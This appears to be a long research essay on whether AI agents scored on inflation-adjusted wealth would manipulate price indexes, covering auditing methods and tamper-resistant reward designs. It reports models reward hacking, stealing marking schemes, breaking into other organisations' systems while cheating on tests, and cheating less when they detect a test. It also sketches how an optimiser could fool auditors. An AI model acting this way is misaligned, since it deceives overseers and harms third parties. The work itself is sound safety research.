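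The cheating has become more elaborate. METR found that Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of one test, using various methods to steal the marking scheme. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, had an AI model review 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 at another test. The reviewing model judged that Opus 4.8 had looked up 63 percent of its successful solutions rather than working them out. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were apparently trying to cheat on tests they had been given broke into the systems of several organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests.

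The Hugging Face incident is the most relevant to a price index, because the models attacked somebody else's computers. A statistics agency's database is a similar target, but the models seem to have been looking for answers, whereas an optimiser would have to change a published figure without anyone correcting it.

Researchers disagree about whether more capable models reward hack more often. Rogero reports that Cursor found they generally do, except among GPT models. On *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark of how readily models exploit test cases, more capable models also generally reward hacked more, except among Claude models. On *SpecBench*, which uses long programming tasks, more capable models reward hacked less.

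Differences in difficulty might explain some of this. Another study that Rogero cites found that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may start cheating again on harder versions. A more capable model can pass more tests honestly, so it has less need to cheat until the tests get harder. An agent scored on real wealth might similarly leave the index alone while it can easily make money, then manipulate it when profits become scarce. This isn't guaranteed, though, because lowering the index could be easier than making money from the start.

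Some newer models cheat less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, inspired by the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorisation. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is only one test, but the result is consistent with Astra's honest record in the vending business.

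### Models that recognise the test

Low cheating rates are harder to interpret if the model has been told or can detect that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, and in some runs added a line to tell them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate was 34 percent without the line and 7 percent with it. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice spent a couple of days on this work and calls it tentative, but the fall for Fable 5.2 is too large to be a fluke.

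Anthropic's own audits provide similar evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of the audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2, a close relative of Fable 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32 percent. cheema notes that Anthropic hasn't said how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

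In Vending-Bench, Fable 5.2 recalled details from a paper about the benchmark, including that each product has a set price elasticity and level of sales. 新智元 reports that the model suspected that customa complaints and supplier bankruptcies were part of the test. It placed only small orders, paid about 40 percent more for the same goods and finished twelfth, with $9,628. Andon Labs attributes only part of this to the model's caution.

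Awareness of being in a simulation can also make a model behave worse. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were only part of the simulation. The simulations may therefore overstate how often an agent would cheat real people, while obvious tests may understate it. It isn't clear which error would be larger for a price index.

### A direct experiment

Vending-Bench shows that agents scored on money will try to influence prices and will lie about them. But it rewards high selling prices, and the cartels that agents formed raised prices. Because its score doesn't use a price index, it can't show whether an agent would push a recorded price down to raise its score.

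Running real businesses wouldn't be a practical way to test whether an AI agent would manipulate a price index. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents think up businesses and run them in the real world. One of these businesses, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503. An agent on that scale couldn't subsidise enough goods to move a national index. In a simulation, the experimenter can make the economy small enough for the agent's spending to affect the index.

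The simplest design would keep most of Vending-Bench and change the score. Five machines would sell the same products in one town, with the agent running one and simple programs running the other four. A few weeks before the end of the year, on a day announced in advance, a simulated statistics office would record the prices in all five. The agent's score would be its final balance divided by the resulting price index.

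Suppose the agent has $10,000 by then and sells $60 of goods a day. If it halves its prices on the survey day and sales don't change, it loses $30. Its machine has a fifth of the weight, so the index falls by 10 percent, and the score rises from 10,000 to

(10,000 − 30) / 0.9 = 11,078.

The W > CT rule for subsidies applies here too. The agent's machine makes a fifth of the town's sales, so the five machines together sell $300 of goods a day, and a one-day discount pays if the agent has more than $300. If the agent's machine had a weight of only 0.5 percent, the threshold would be $12,000 and the discount wouldn't pay. The experimenter could vary the weight and see whether the discounts stop near the predicted point. If they did, that would be strong evidence that the agent was deliberately manipulating the index.

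An agent might also cut its prices late in the year to clear its stock. To allow for this, the experimenter should run three versions:

- The score is the balance in dollars, and the survey has no effect on it.
- The score is the balance divided by an index of prices in another town, which the agent can't affect.
- The score is the balance divided by the local index.

The experimenter would mainly compare the agent's price on the survey day with its prices in the weeks before and after. If the price dips only in the third version, neither stock clearance nor the mere mention of an index can explain it. The simulation records all prices daily, so the experimenter would also know how far the index had departed from actual prices.

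A one-day sale is legal, and an agent could reasonably think that the rules encourage it. A test for worse behaviour could have the statistics office ask each operator to email a price list, and keep the lists in a file that the agent can edit but isn't permitted to. The agent could then lower the index honestly, by holding a sale, or dishonestly, by sending a false list or altering the file. In half the runs, the instructions could also state that the owner wants to be able to buy more and doesn't want the agent to influence the index. An agent that influenced it anyway would be knowingly working against its owner.

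This experiment wouldn't be expensive. Andon Labs puts the cost of a simulated year at $104 with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Twelve runs of each of the three versions would cost about $3,700 with GPT-6 Sol and $29,000 with GPT-6 Astra. Suppose the agent held a survey-day sale in five of the twelve runs with the local index and in none of the twelve with the other town's index. If the choice of index had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance only about one time in 27.

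A second experiment could put AI agents in charge of all five machines and score each agent with the local index. If they all halved their prices on the survey day, the index would halve and a balance of $10,000 would score almost 20,000. Agents that can organise a cartel to raise prices could presumably also organise a joint price cut. They might do best by keeping prices high all year and cutting them together only on the survey day. If the experimenter judged them only on who finished first, they would have no reason to cut prices together, because a lower index raises everyone's score by the same percentage.

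The experimenter would have to watch for models that recognise the test. Changing the products and the setting would help, as would repeating some runs with peralice's line about measuring behaviour. If the line made survey-day sales rarer, the rate without it would better indicate how the agent behaves when it doesn't think anyone is watching, though even that rate might be too low.

The agent might also leave the index alone because it hasn't thought of manipulating it. To check, the experimenter could ask the same model, in a separate conversation, to list every way to raise the score. If the model lists the survey-day sale but never holds one, it has shown some restraint. If it doesn't list the sale, it or its successor may behave differently after discovering this method.

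## Checking whether an index has been manipulated

In a simulation, the experimenter can look up the true prices, but the auditor of a real index has to check whether it disagrees with independently collected prices, with other economic figures that should move with prices, or with the agency's own records.

### Collecting the prices again

Argentina's false statistics prompted the best-known attempt to collect prices independently. In March 2008, the economist Alberto Cavallo began publishing daily indexes of Argentine food prices, using software that read prices from supermarkets' websites. Cavallo and Rigobon describe how they extended this work to other countries through the Billion Prices Project at MIT. By 2010 the project was recording 5 million prices a day from over 300 retailers in 50 countries.

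In *Online and official price indexes*, Cavallo (2013) tested the official inflation figures of five Latin American countries. Every day from October 2007 to March 2011, software collected prices from one supermarket's website in each country. He used the largest supermarket in every country except Venezuela, where he used a smaller retailer. Cavallo averaged the price changes within each category, such as milk or cleaning products, and combined the categories using the official weights. The Venezuelan data had no usable categories, so he took a simple average. He then compared the results with official inflation for food, drink and household goods.

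| Country | Official inflation per year | Online inflation per year | Gap in points | Correlation of annual rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argentina | 8.38% | 20.14% | +11.76 | 0.84 |
| Brazil | 5.91% | 4.72% | −1.19 | 0.09 |
| Chile | 3.19% | 3.00% | −0.19 | 0.97 |
| Colombia | 3.73% | 4.88% | +1.15 | 0.89 |
| Venezuela | 29.38% | 27.43% | −1.95 | −0.08 |

Over the whole period, Argentina's online index more than doubled while the official one rose by 35 percent, so the online increase was nearly three times as large.

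The other four countries serve as a control group for problems that could arise in any of the five: online prices might behave differently from shop prices, a single supermarket might not represent a country, and Cavallo's method leaves out some adjustments that agencies make. In those four countries the gap was never more than 2 points, and Argentina's was six times the largest of them. Argentina's later data provide a second control, because *Real-Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021) shows that official inflation came back into line with online inflation after the government changed.

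The control group can't rule out something peculiar to the Argentine supermarket, so Cavallo tried several other explanations:

- A small online-only supermarket with richer customers also showed much higher inflation than the official figures.
- The 597 products that the government had put under price controls at some point rose about as fast as the others, because shops raised prices quickly once the controls ended.
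- A basket of 45 basic foods, copied from the one INDEC used to measure extreme poverty, rose by 91 percent online and 31 percent in the official figures.

An auditor who judged the indexes by their correlation with online prices, shown in the last column of the table, would have cleared Argentina and suspected Brazil and Venezuela. A single shop can change its prices earlier or later than the rest of the economy, which lowers the correlation even if nobody has manipulated the index. The Brazilian supermarket, for example, tended to raise many prices at once every few months. Scaling down real data, as Argentina's officials seem to have done, preserves the timing of price changes, so the correlation stays high. An auditor should therefore compare the total change in the index with the total change in online prices over a year or more.

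Cavallo found that he could reproduce the official Argentine index quite well by taking a third of each day's online inflation. He suggests that officials altered the total at the end of the calculation, which only a handful of people would have seen. The fit doesn't establish this, because many changes to individual prices could have led to a similar total, and former staff have described several such changes.

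He also tested whether INDEC could have got its figures by picking favourable products. Already knowing how prices had changed, he chose the product with the lowest inflation in each narrow category. Inflation for these products was still often twice the official rate, and he concluded that no subset of the data could produce figures as low as the government's. That conclusion is too strong, because he used the same products throughout, whereas INDEC's rule for dropping products after sharp price rises could remove different ones each month.

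### What independent prices miss

Comparing the index with independent prices is a good way to detect falsified records. It can also reveal a subsidy limited to the agency's sample, since the software records nearly everything a shop sells (781 kinds of milk in the Argentine case). A subsidy on all sales would go undetected, because the prices really are lower.

Cavallo's index couldn't have detected manipulated weights, because it used the official ones. Argentina's 2026 dispute is about an outdated basket, not false prices, and an independent index can help with such a dispute only if its weights are independent too. Websites don't show how much people buy, so the weights have to come from another source, usually a survey of household spending.

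Cavallo's comparison also can't detect manipulation of prices it doesn't cover. The supermarket's categories made up 48.5 percent of the Argentine consumer price index, and only 28 to 31 percent of the indexes in Brazil, Chile and Colombia. If officials had left the supermarket goods alone and taken 10 points a year off the inflation rate of everything else, they would have lowered total inflation by about 5 points without Cavallo finding a gap. PriceStats covers more kinds of goods, but Cavallo and Rigobon note that it still lacks most services. They found no sign that China understated food inflation, but couldn't test the full index because China doesn't publish its weights.

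An auditor also needs to compare prices from the same stage of the supply chain. The Greek consumer protection authority announced 1,898 price cuts between 1 April and 24 June 2026, 1,116 of them on beef and pork. Official statistics for May showed no monthly fall in the price of either. Dnews' *Αρχή Καταναλωτή και ΕΛΣΤΑΤ δίνουν διαφορετική εικόνα για τις τιμές* (2026) explains that the authority counted cuts in the price lists that suppliers send to supermarkets, while the statistics office records what shoppers pay. Both could be right if supermarkets did not pass the cuts on to shoppers.

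Small manipulations are hard to detect. If an unmanipulated index can differ from an online one by 2 percentage points a year, an optimiser that lowered measured inflation by 1 point a year would probably have gone unnoticed in Cavallo's study. Over twenty years, this would raise its score by 22 percent. A longer comparison would help, because gaps between unmanipulated and online indexes tend to close, while a steady bias accumulates. In the United States, the online and official indexes stayed close for over seven years, with only temporary differences.

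### Figures that should move with prices

An auditor who can't collect prices can look at other figures that depend on them. Regional price indexes are the most direct, and in Argentina several provinces showed far higher inflation than INDEC. But a regional index is useful only if the region can contradict the national figure without jeopardising its funding. Argentine provinces rely on tax revenue from the national government, and Cavallo reports that seven of them announced they would stop publishing their own figures.

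Wage settlements show what employers and unions believe about inflation. Argentina's government raised the minimum wage by about 25 percent in both 2011 and 2012, which would have been a large real increase if the official inflation figures had been accurate. Wages can also rise because workers have become more productive, so one large settlement is weak evidence of manipulation. Where wages follow the official index automatically, as many did in wartime Britain, they reproduce its errors.

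Household surveys need more care, because people often think inflation is higher than an unmanipulated index shows. In Russia, official inflation was 6.87 percent in October 2026, but people put it at 15 percent and expected 13.5 percent over the coming year, according to Аргументы Недели's *Официальная инфляция — 7%, а в чеке — 15%* (2026). That gap alone doesn't prove falsification. Николов, in *Между ценовия индекс и възприятието за инфлация*, gives a likely reason for such gaps, which is that people buy food every week and notice its price. Between 2015 and the end of 2025, Bulgarian food prices rose by 82 percent and prices overall by 44 percent, while clothing and shoes rose by only 10 percent and communications became cheaper. The auditor should therefore look for a sudden change in the gap, like the one in Argentina soon after the takeover of INDEC, although an optimiser that lowered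 the index slowly might avoid causing one.

The GDP deflator is a useful check on the consumer price index if the agency calculates it from separate data. In Argentina, the deflator rose faster than the consumer price index from 2007. The two can differ without manipulation, because the deflator covers goods bought by companies and the government and leaves out imports, but such differences are usually small and temporary. Argentina's deflator still rose more slowly than online prices. When Cavallo deflated the country's nominal GDP with the online index, he found growth of 0.5 percent in the year to March 2011, compared with an official figure of about 10 percent.

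Official poverty figures did not provide an independent check on the price index, because INDEC used its own food prices to set the poverty line. INDEC reported a poverty rate of 9.9 percent in early 2011, while Cavallo gets 25.9 percent using online food prices.

### Food shares in household budgets

As households get richer, they spend a smaller share of their budgets on food. The curve that relates this share to income is called an Engel curve. If real incomes have risen in the official figures but the food share hasn't fallen, the price index may be too low.

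The economist Bruce Hamilton turned this idea into a method for estimating errors in a price index. He was looking for an index that rose too fast, but the same calculation can detect one that rises too slowly. Almås, Beatty and Crossley (2018), in *Lost in Translation*, set out the usual equation:

w = α + γ ln(p_f/p_n) + β ln(x/P).

Here w is the share of a household's budget that goes to food, x is its money income, p_f and p_n are the prices of food and of other goods, and P is the price index. The number β is negative because richer households spend a smaller share on food. If food has not become cheaper or dearer relative to other goods, the ratio of true prices P* to the official index is

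P*/P = exp[(w − ŵ)/(−β)],

where w is now the food share that a survey finds and ŵ is the share that the equation predicts from official real income.

Suppose β is −0.1 and food used to take 30 percent of household budgets. Money incomes then rise by 50 percent and the official index by 20 percent, so official real income rises by 25 percent. The food share should fall by 0.1 × ln 1.25, or 2.2 points, to 27.8 percent. If the share in a survey is 29 percent instead, the formula gives P*/P = exp(0.0123/0.1) = 1.13. Prices have really risen by about 36 percent, and real incomes by about 10 percent.

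This method needs no price data for rents, haircuts or anything else that websites don't list, so it can catch falsification in the part of the index that Cavallo couldn't test. But it is imprecise. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the surveyed food share would change the estimate of true prices by about 10 percent.

Almås and colleagues also found an inconsistency in Hamilton's method. It estimates a single price index for everybody, which would be correct only if rich and poor households divided their budgets in the same way. But β would then be zero, and the formula divides by β. In practice, the method mixes errors in the index with differences between the inflation rates of rich and poor households, which made the estimated error for the United States in the 1990s almost 40 percent too large. Almås and colleagues correct this by first working out whose cost of living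 each index measures, then comparing the indexes at the same level of income.

The method also treats any other change in eating habits as an error in the index, unless the auditor allows for it. Logan, in *Are Engel Curve Estimates of CPI Bias Biased?*, found that allowing for the changing effect of household size altered US estimates for 1888–1935 by at least 25 percent, and usually by more than 50. An optimiser could exploit this by, for example, paying for free school meals. Families would then spend less on food and appear richer, which would help to hide a falsified index.

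### Recalculating the index from the agency's records

An auditor with access to the agency's records should first recalculate the published figure using the agency's own formula. This would reveal if officials had divided the final figure by three, but not if they had altered the individual prices, because the altered prices would produce the same false figure.

Recalculating the index with a different formula or different weights can show whether a low figure depends on one convenient choice. It can also expose errors in quantities, like the apparent change of units in the British flavoured milk data. False prices will usually lower the index under every formula, so agreement between formulas doesn't show that the prices are right. Formulas also give different results when nobody has manipulated the index, so the auditor needs to know how large those differences normally are.

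Argentina's delay in adopting a new basket shows why the full records matter. In early February 2026, Jorge Otaola of Reuters reported that the government expected January inflation of about 2.5 percent under the old basket, and that market sources put it at about 3.2 percent under the new one. The published figure was 2.9 percent, according to AP's *Argentina’s monthly inflation ticks up as Milei faces backlash* (2026), and the economy minister said that the new basket would have given a tenth of a point less. If he was right, outsiders were wrong to expect the new basket to raise the figure. INDEC, the national statistics agency, could have settled the matter by publishing both calculations and their underlying data.

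The auditor can test for chain drift by adding an imaginary final month in which all prices and quantities return to their starting values. The index should then return to 1. In the earlier washing powder example, the chained index would end at 0.901 because of the half-price sale. The test works only for products that were available throughout, and it doesn't detect false prices. A fixed-basket index always passes, even if someone has manipulated it.

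The auditor should also check how each product's price changed just before the agency dropped it. Cavallo and Rigobon point out that shops often hold clearance sales before a product disappears, so in an index that hasn't been manipulated, many products should leave after a price fall. Suppose that in one year 600 products jump by more than 20 percent in a month and 600 others fall by as much. If the agency drops 300 of those that rose and 30 of those that fell, the auditor should find the 300 products in the shops and put them back in the index. This check detects selective dropping but not a cap on recorded increases, because capped products stay in the index. To find a cap, the auditor can look for an unusual number of increases at exactly the same percentage.

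A subsidy limited to the sample will show up as a difference in price changes between sampled and unsampled shops. The auditor picks unsampled shops at random and follows the same products in both groups. If price changes typically vary by 10 percentage points from product to product, the auditor could detect a difference of about 1 point with 1,000 products in each group, or about 0.3 points with 10,000. The comparison would miss a discount that covers every shop. It also requires giving the auditor the list of sampled shops, which creates another way for the list to leak.

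Some agencies are making this kind of attack harder by no longer relying on small samples. Statistics Estonia used to track about 800 goods and services, of which around 300 were food. ERR's *How is the new consumer price index calculated?* reports that the agency now receives checkout data covering shops' entire assortments, including the quantities sold. An optimiser therefore can't target a few sampled products in those shops. But retailers supply this data, so an optimiser that owned a large chain could falsify thousands of prices at once. Auditors could compare the data with customers' receipts.

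Quality adjustments are harder to check, but online data help where many versions of a product are on sale at once. Cavallo and Rigobon compared the official US index for televisions, which uses hedonic adjustment, with a simple index of online prices. The simple index came close to the official one when it covered 500 models, but matched it less closely with 50. An auditor could use the same comparison to spot a badly overstated adjustment. It would not catch a manufacturer that launched each model at an inflated price and then cut it, because the simple index would count those cuts too.

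Benford's law offers a check that needs only the published figures. In many sets of numbers that range over several orders of magnitude, about 30 percent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with 9. Invented numbers often don't follow this pattern. *On the Possibility of Using Benford´s Law to Analyze Manipulation* proposes applying the law to inflation rates, and examines the problems caused by changing a price index's base year or joining several series together.

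Argentina's official inflation rates for 2006–2015 fail the Benford's law test, but the test deserves little weight. The law predicts how often each digit appears as the first nonzero digit, with 1 the most common. A series that follows the law would still follow it if officials divided every figure by a constant such as three. An accurate series can also fail the test. If monthly inflation stayed between 0.5 and 0.9 percent for years, no figure would have 1 as its first nonzero digit.

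### An optimiser that also attacks the audit

Argentina's government fined economists who published their own inflation figures, but it couldn't stop Alberto Cavallo from collecting Argentine prices online while he was in the United States. A capable artificial optimiser might be able to stop this kind of check, since it could interfere with websites or computers in any country.

Online prices may be the easiest evidence to falsify. A shop's website could detect the auditor's software and show it lower prices than it shows to customers. Grocery websites already show different prices for different postcodes, so this wouldn't require new technology. A shop could also list products at half price and never have them in stock. The auditor can guard against that by recording which products are available, as Cavallo has done for retailers in seven countries.

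The auditor can send people to shops to compare the prices there with those online. Cavallo and Rigobon describe a study in which more than 370 freelance workers scanned barcodes and photographed price tags for over 24,000 products in 56 large retailers. About 72 percent of the prices were identical online and in the shop. More than a quarter differed even though nobody was known to be deceiving the software, so a few mismatches wouldn't be suspicious. The auditor should look for online prices that are consistently lower than shop prices.

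An AI system could also fill in thousands of online questionnaires while posing as ordinary households. Interviewing people in their homes would make this much harder but cost the auditor more. Separate institutions can then keep copies of the auditor's data, so that an optimiser would have to alter every copy.

The cost of an attack depends on how the auditor combines the evidence. Suppose it would cost an optimiser $10 million to falsify the online prices, $50 million to falsify a household survey, and $200 million to deceive buyers whom the auditor sends to shops chosen at random. If the auditor investigates whenever any of the three differs from the index, the optimiser has to falsify all of them, for $260 million. If the auditor accepts the result that at least two of the three support, the optimiser needs to falsify only the online prices and the survey, for $60 million. If the auditor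 averages the three, it might be enough to falsify the online prices by a large amount, for little more than $10 million.

Investigating every disagreement leads to more false alarms. If each of three sources disagrees with an unmanipulated index in 5 percent of years, and their errors are independent, at least one will disagree in about 14 percent of years. The auditor would need enough money and patience to investigate these alarms, or people would start to ignore them.

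Using several sources makes manipulation harder only if the sources are separate. Truflation (2026), a company that publishes a daily index for Argentina, says it uses more than ten independent data providers and over 5 million data points. An auditor would want to know whether several of those providers take their prices from the same few supermarkets, because one false price list could then affect them all. Independent indexes can also disappear. According to its page *Real Inflation Argentina* (2017), Cavallo's original website stopped publishing an Argentine index in February 2018 to concentrate on Venezuela. The index therefore wasn't available to the public when the dispute over the basket began in 2026.

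Combining random purchases in shops, household records of rent and other services, and a recalculation from the agency's raw data would probably make undetected manipulation most expensive. Buyers who pay at the till and keep their receipts are hard to fool if the optimiser doesn't know who they are or when they will come. To fool them, it would have to lower prices for nearly everyone, which would cost about as much as subsidising all sales. Bank records could show what tenants pay, including fees that a landlord has moved out of the rent. Online prices would still provide a cheap daily warning.

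Even this audit could not easily settle disputes over quality, because a receipt records what a phone cost but not how much better it is than last year's. An optimiser that could no longer falsify prices undetected would have good reason to manipulate quality adjustments instead, since honest experts already disagree about them.

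## Designing a deflator the optimiser cannot move

An audit can catch manipulation only after the optimiser has tried it. A designer could also choose a deflator that the optimiser would gain little by manipulating.

### Changing the rule or its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between an agent tampering with the rule that computes its reward and tampering with the rule's inputs. In the paper's main example, an agent on a grid earns a point for each diamond it pushes into a goal area and loses one for each rock. It can tamper with the rule by stepping on a square that makes rocks earn points too, or with the inputs by taping pictures of diamonds over its own camera.

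A deflator's rule is its basket, weights and formula, and its inputs are the recorded prices. Argentina's officials tampered with the rule when they dropped products whose prices had jumped, and with the inputs when they replaced the prices collectors had found. A subsidy on all sales tampers with neither, because the rule stays the same and the recorded prices are true. A design can therefore prevent both kinds of tampering and still let a rich optimiser lower the index by paying for subsidies.

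### A frozen basket and formula

The simplest way to protect the rule is to write the basket, weights and formula into the objective at the start and never change them. Lobbying for new weights or more generous quality adjustments would then be useless. A fixed-basket formula would also prevent chain drift.

The general approach, which Everitt and colleagues call current-RF optimisation, is for the agent to judge all future outcomes by the reward function (RF) it has now. Suppose the owner plans to replace the basket after five years. An optimiser that expects its later decisions to follow the new basket has a reason to stop the owner, because those decisions would score worse by the present basket. An optimiser that plans as if it would always follow the present basket has no such reason. Since any basket eventually needs updating, the second kind is safer here.

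This reasoning assumes that the reward function doesn't itself affect the world. An official price index does, since a firm that lowered it could also save on wages tied to it. An index that only the owner calculates and uses fits the assumption better.

A frozen basket also becomes cheaper to attack as it ages. In the British shopping data of Fox and colleagues, only 32 percent of spending was still on the original products after eight years. The data track individual products, so an index of broad categories such as bread would age more slowly. But if the whole basket aged this quickly, an optimiser would have to subsidise only about a third of current spending to discount everything in it. The threshold for a month-long discount would fall from $1.7 trillion to about $530 billion.

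An optimiser can cheaply subsidise products that almost nobody buys. Suppose products with a combined weight of 40 percent in the index have fallen out of use. The optimiser could buy the last few manufacturers, sell the products at a token price and raise its score by about two-thirds. If a product has disappeared, someone has to decide how to replace it, which opens the rule to manipulation again.

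Freezing the rule doesn't protect the inputs. Everitt and colleagues discuss protecting them by basing the reward on the optimiser's own beliefs about the world. An optimiser that forged a price list would still believe that shops charge more than the list shows, so the forgery wouldn't raise its score. However, the designer would need a reliable way to read those beliefs. Nobody has one for a human fund manager, and one would be hard to build for an AI system.

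### Prices in a world without the optimiser

Another design divides wealth by what the index would have been if the optimiser had done nothing. The idea comes from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), which aims to stop agents from using "delicate" parts of the world as a means to an end. A part is delicate if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. One of the paper's examples is the market price of an asset.

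A path-specific objective counts all the effects of an action except those that pass through the delicate part. In a simple test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects a reward of 10. The path-specific agent evaluates the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path for a reward of 1.

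For a deflator, let P̂ be the index in a world where the optimiser stayed passive. The score is

S = W / P̂.

No subsidy or bribe can raise this score by lowering the index, because nothing the optimiser does changes P̂. But the deflator then adjusts only for inflation that would have happened anyway, which removes much of the point of having one. At any one date, P̂ is the same for every plan, so if the future is certain, the optimiser picks the plan that ends with the most money. If it could persuade a central bank to double all prices, the money value of its assets might double, which would double its score.

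A full path-specific objective would also calculate W as if the optimiser had not changed any prices. An optimiser that owned a fuel supply would then plan as if holding back output couldn't raise the price of fuel, so it would behave like a small competitor. This would be a large benefit, but someone would have to estimate what the optimiser would have earned at prices that never existed.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the delicate part. The designer can simulate the world with a passive agent, assume a rule for how things normally develop, or fix everything at its starting value. For a price index, the last method keeps P̂ at 1, so the optimiser is scored on nominal wealth. A rule might assume inflation of 2 percent a year. If a war pushed it to 6 percent for ten years, the deflator would be 1.22 instead of 1.79, and the score would be 47 percent too high. A simulation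 could allow for the war, but it would have to use data that the optimiser can't influence.

Experiments can't generally reveal these effects over more than one time step, so the designer has to trust the simulation or make further assumptions. Trusting the simulation is risky. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that when an agent has a wide enough range of plans, a model that doesn't rank them all correctly will prefer some plan to a truly better one, unless the model or reality treats all plans as equal. The paper also derives a horizon within which the possible loss stays small, so a simulation is safer for short plans than for long ones. Simulation errors matter most for the full version, since an error in P̂ alone changes every plan's score by the same proportion.

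Removing the incentive to move prices doesn't stop the optimiser from moving them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated system that recommends articles. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences, but preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. A very large firm would similarly affect many prices just by doing business.

### The highest of several indexes

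The designer could also divide wealth by whichever of several indexes is highest:

S = W / max(P₁, P₂, P₃).

Suppose three price indices, based on shop visits, receipts and online prices, stand at 1.20, 1.22 and 1.25, and the optimiser's wealth is divided by the highest. Lowering only the first index gains the optimiser nothing. To raise its score by 5 percent, it has to bring all three down to 1.19. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies similar caution to AI training, by optimising for the worst case among the true objectives that have a given correlation with the measured one.

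Using three indexes works best when they have different weaknesses. A forged price list may distort only one of them, but a subsidy on all sales lowers all three, so the W > CT threshold doesn't change.

The highest index will usually be too high. If each index has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points a year, the highest of three overstates inflation by about 1.7 points a year on average. Picking the highest every year would overstate the price level by about 18 percent after ten years. Picking the index with the largest total rise over the ten years would reduce this to about 5 percent, because the yearly errors partly cancel. Using the median would avoid the bias, but the optimiser would then need to move only two indices instead of all three.

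The optimiser would also gain if the highest index were discontinued, as some private indexes in Argentina were after the government fined their authors. The objective should therefore include a rule for discontinued indexes. One option is to extend the index at its recent growth rate until the owner finds a replacement.

### A basket the optimiser must deliver

The owner could instead require the optimiser to turn its money into goods, and score it by the number of baskets it delivers. Forging the price list then doesn't help, because the optimiser still has to pay what shops charge. Subsidies don't help either. If the optimiser subsidises a tenth of every price, it pays 90 cents at the till and 10 cents in subsidy for each dollar's worth of goods it buys for its owner, as well as subsidising everyone else. Its score rises only if goods become cheaper to produce or if sellers bear the loss,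 as they would under a price freeze.

Most of this protection disappears if the owner makes only a small test purchase. Suppose the optimiser has $1 trillion, and the owner buys $1 million of goods and uses the price paid as the deflator. If the optimiser identifies the purchase, it can secretly pay $500,000 of the bill, which halves the measured price and doubles its score.

Delivering the whole fortune would prevent this but is hardly practical. One trillion dollars is about 60 percent of what US consumers normally spend in a month, so spending it that quickly would drive up prices. The optimiser could spread the purchases over ten years, but the owner would have to wait for the result and would receive far more groceries than anyone could eat.

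An optimiser that has to deliver the goods could also cheat on their quality. If the list says "a loaf of bread" and "a two-bedroom flat", it could deliver stale bread and flats in towns where few people want to live. The owner could hire inspectors to reject bad goods, but then the optimiser would have a reason to deceive or bribe the inspectors.

### A limit on the credit for falling prices

A designer who can't prevent manipulation can limit what it earns. Let F be a floor, and divide wealth by whichever is higher, the index or the floor:

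S = W / max(P, F).

If the index is 1.20 and the floor is 1.15, the optimiser can raise its score by at most 4.3 percent by lowering the index. This limit applies to every way of lowering the index, including those the designer hasn't thought of.

A limited gain can still be worth pursuing, since 4.3 percent of $1 trillion is $43 billion. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies a related design, in which the agent's whole reward has an upper bound. It calculates the best possible behaviour in small grid worlds where the agent can tamper with its reward. Without a penalty, the best plan included one act of tampering in the first setting and two in the second, although these were worth only 0.012 and 0.048 respectively. A penalty per act of more than 0.0114 in the first setting, or 0.035 in the second, was enough to stop the tampering. These figures assume an agent that sees the whole grid,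 and may not hold for the trained agents, which saw only part of it. But they suggest that a floor would work well with penalties, because the designer would know how large a gain the penalty has to outweigh.

The floor on the deflator has to keep up with inflation. If it rises by 2 percent a year while prices rise by 3 percent, the optimiser could gain up to 22 percent after twenty years. If the floor is too high, the optimiser gets no credit for making goods genuinely cheaper.

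### Plain money

Scoring the optimiser on nominal wealth leaves it no price index to manipulate. Few alternatives are better for a small agent with a short task. The owner can still calculate real wealth afterwards, as long as the result doesn't affect the agent's reward. But an optimiser large enough to influence inflation would again have an incentive to cause it.

The table compares the designs for an optimiser that scores 1,000 if it does nothing:

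- A false record costs 1 percent of its wealth and makes one data source show a 10 percent fall in prices.
- A subsidy costs 2 percent and lowers all prices by 10 percent while it lasts.
- An invention costs 2 percent and lowers all prices by 10 percent for good.
- Inflation doubles all prices and the money value of the optimiser's assets.

| Design | False record | Subsidy | Invention | Inflation |
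| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary index | 1,100 | 1,089 | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Frozen basket | 1,100 | 1,089 | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Counterfactual index (deflator only) | 990 | 980 | 980 | 2,000 |
| Highest of three indexes | 990 | 1,089 | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Full delivery of the basket | 990 | 980 | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Floor at 0.95 | 1,042 | 1,032 | 1,032 | 1,000 |
| Plain money | 990 | 980 | 980 | 2,000 |

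Full delivery is the only design that rewards the invention and none of the other three strategies, but it is the least practical. A designer could instead combine some of the other designs. For example, with the highest of three indexes and a floor at 0.95, the false record scores 990 and the subsidy scores 1,032.

### Whether a theorem rules out a safe index

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove a theorem about hackable objectives, those that rank some pair of plans in opposite orders. It has three conditions:

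- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- Each objective adds up rewards that depend only on the current state and action.
- The available plans include at least one plan together with every slight change to the probabilities with which it chooses its actions.

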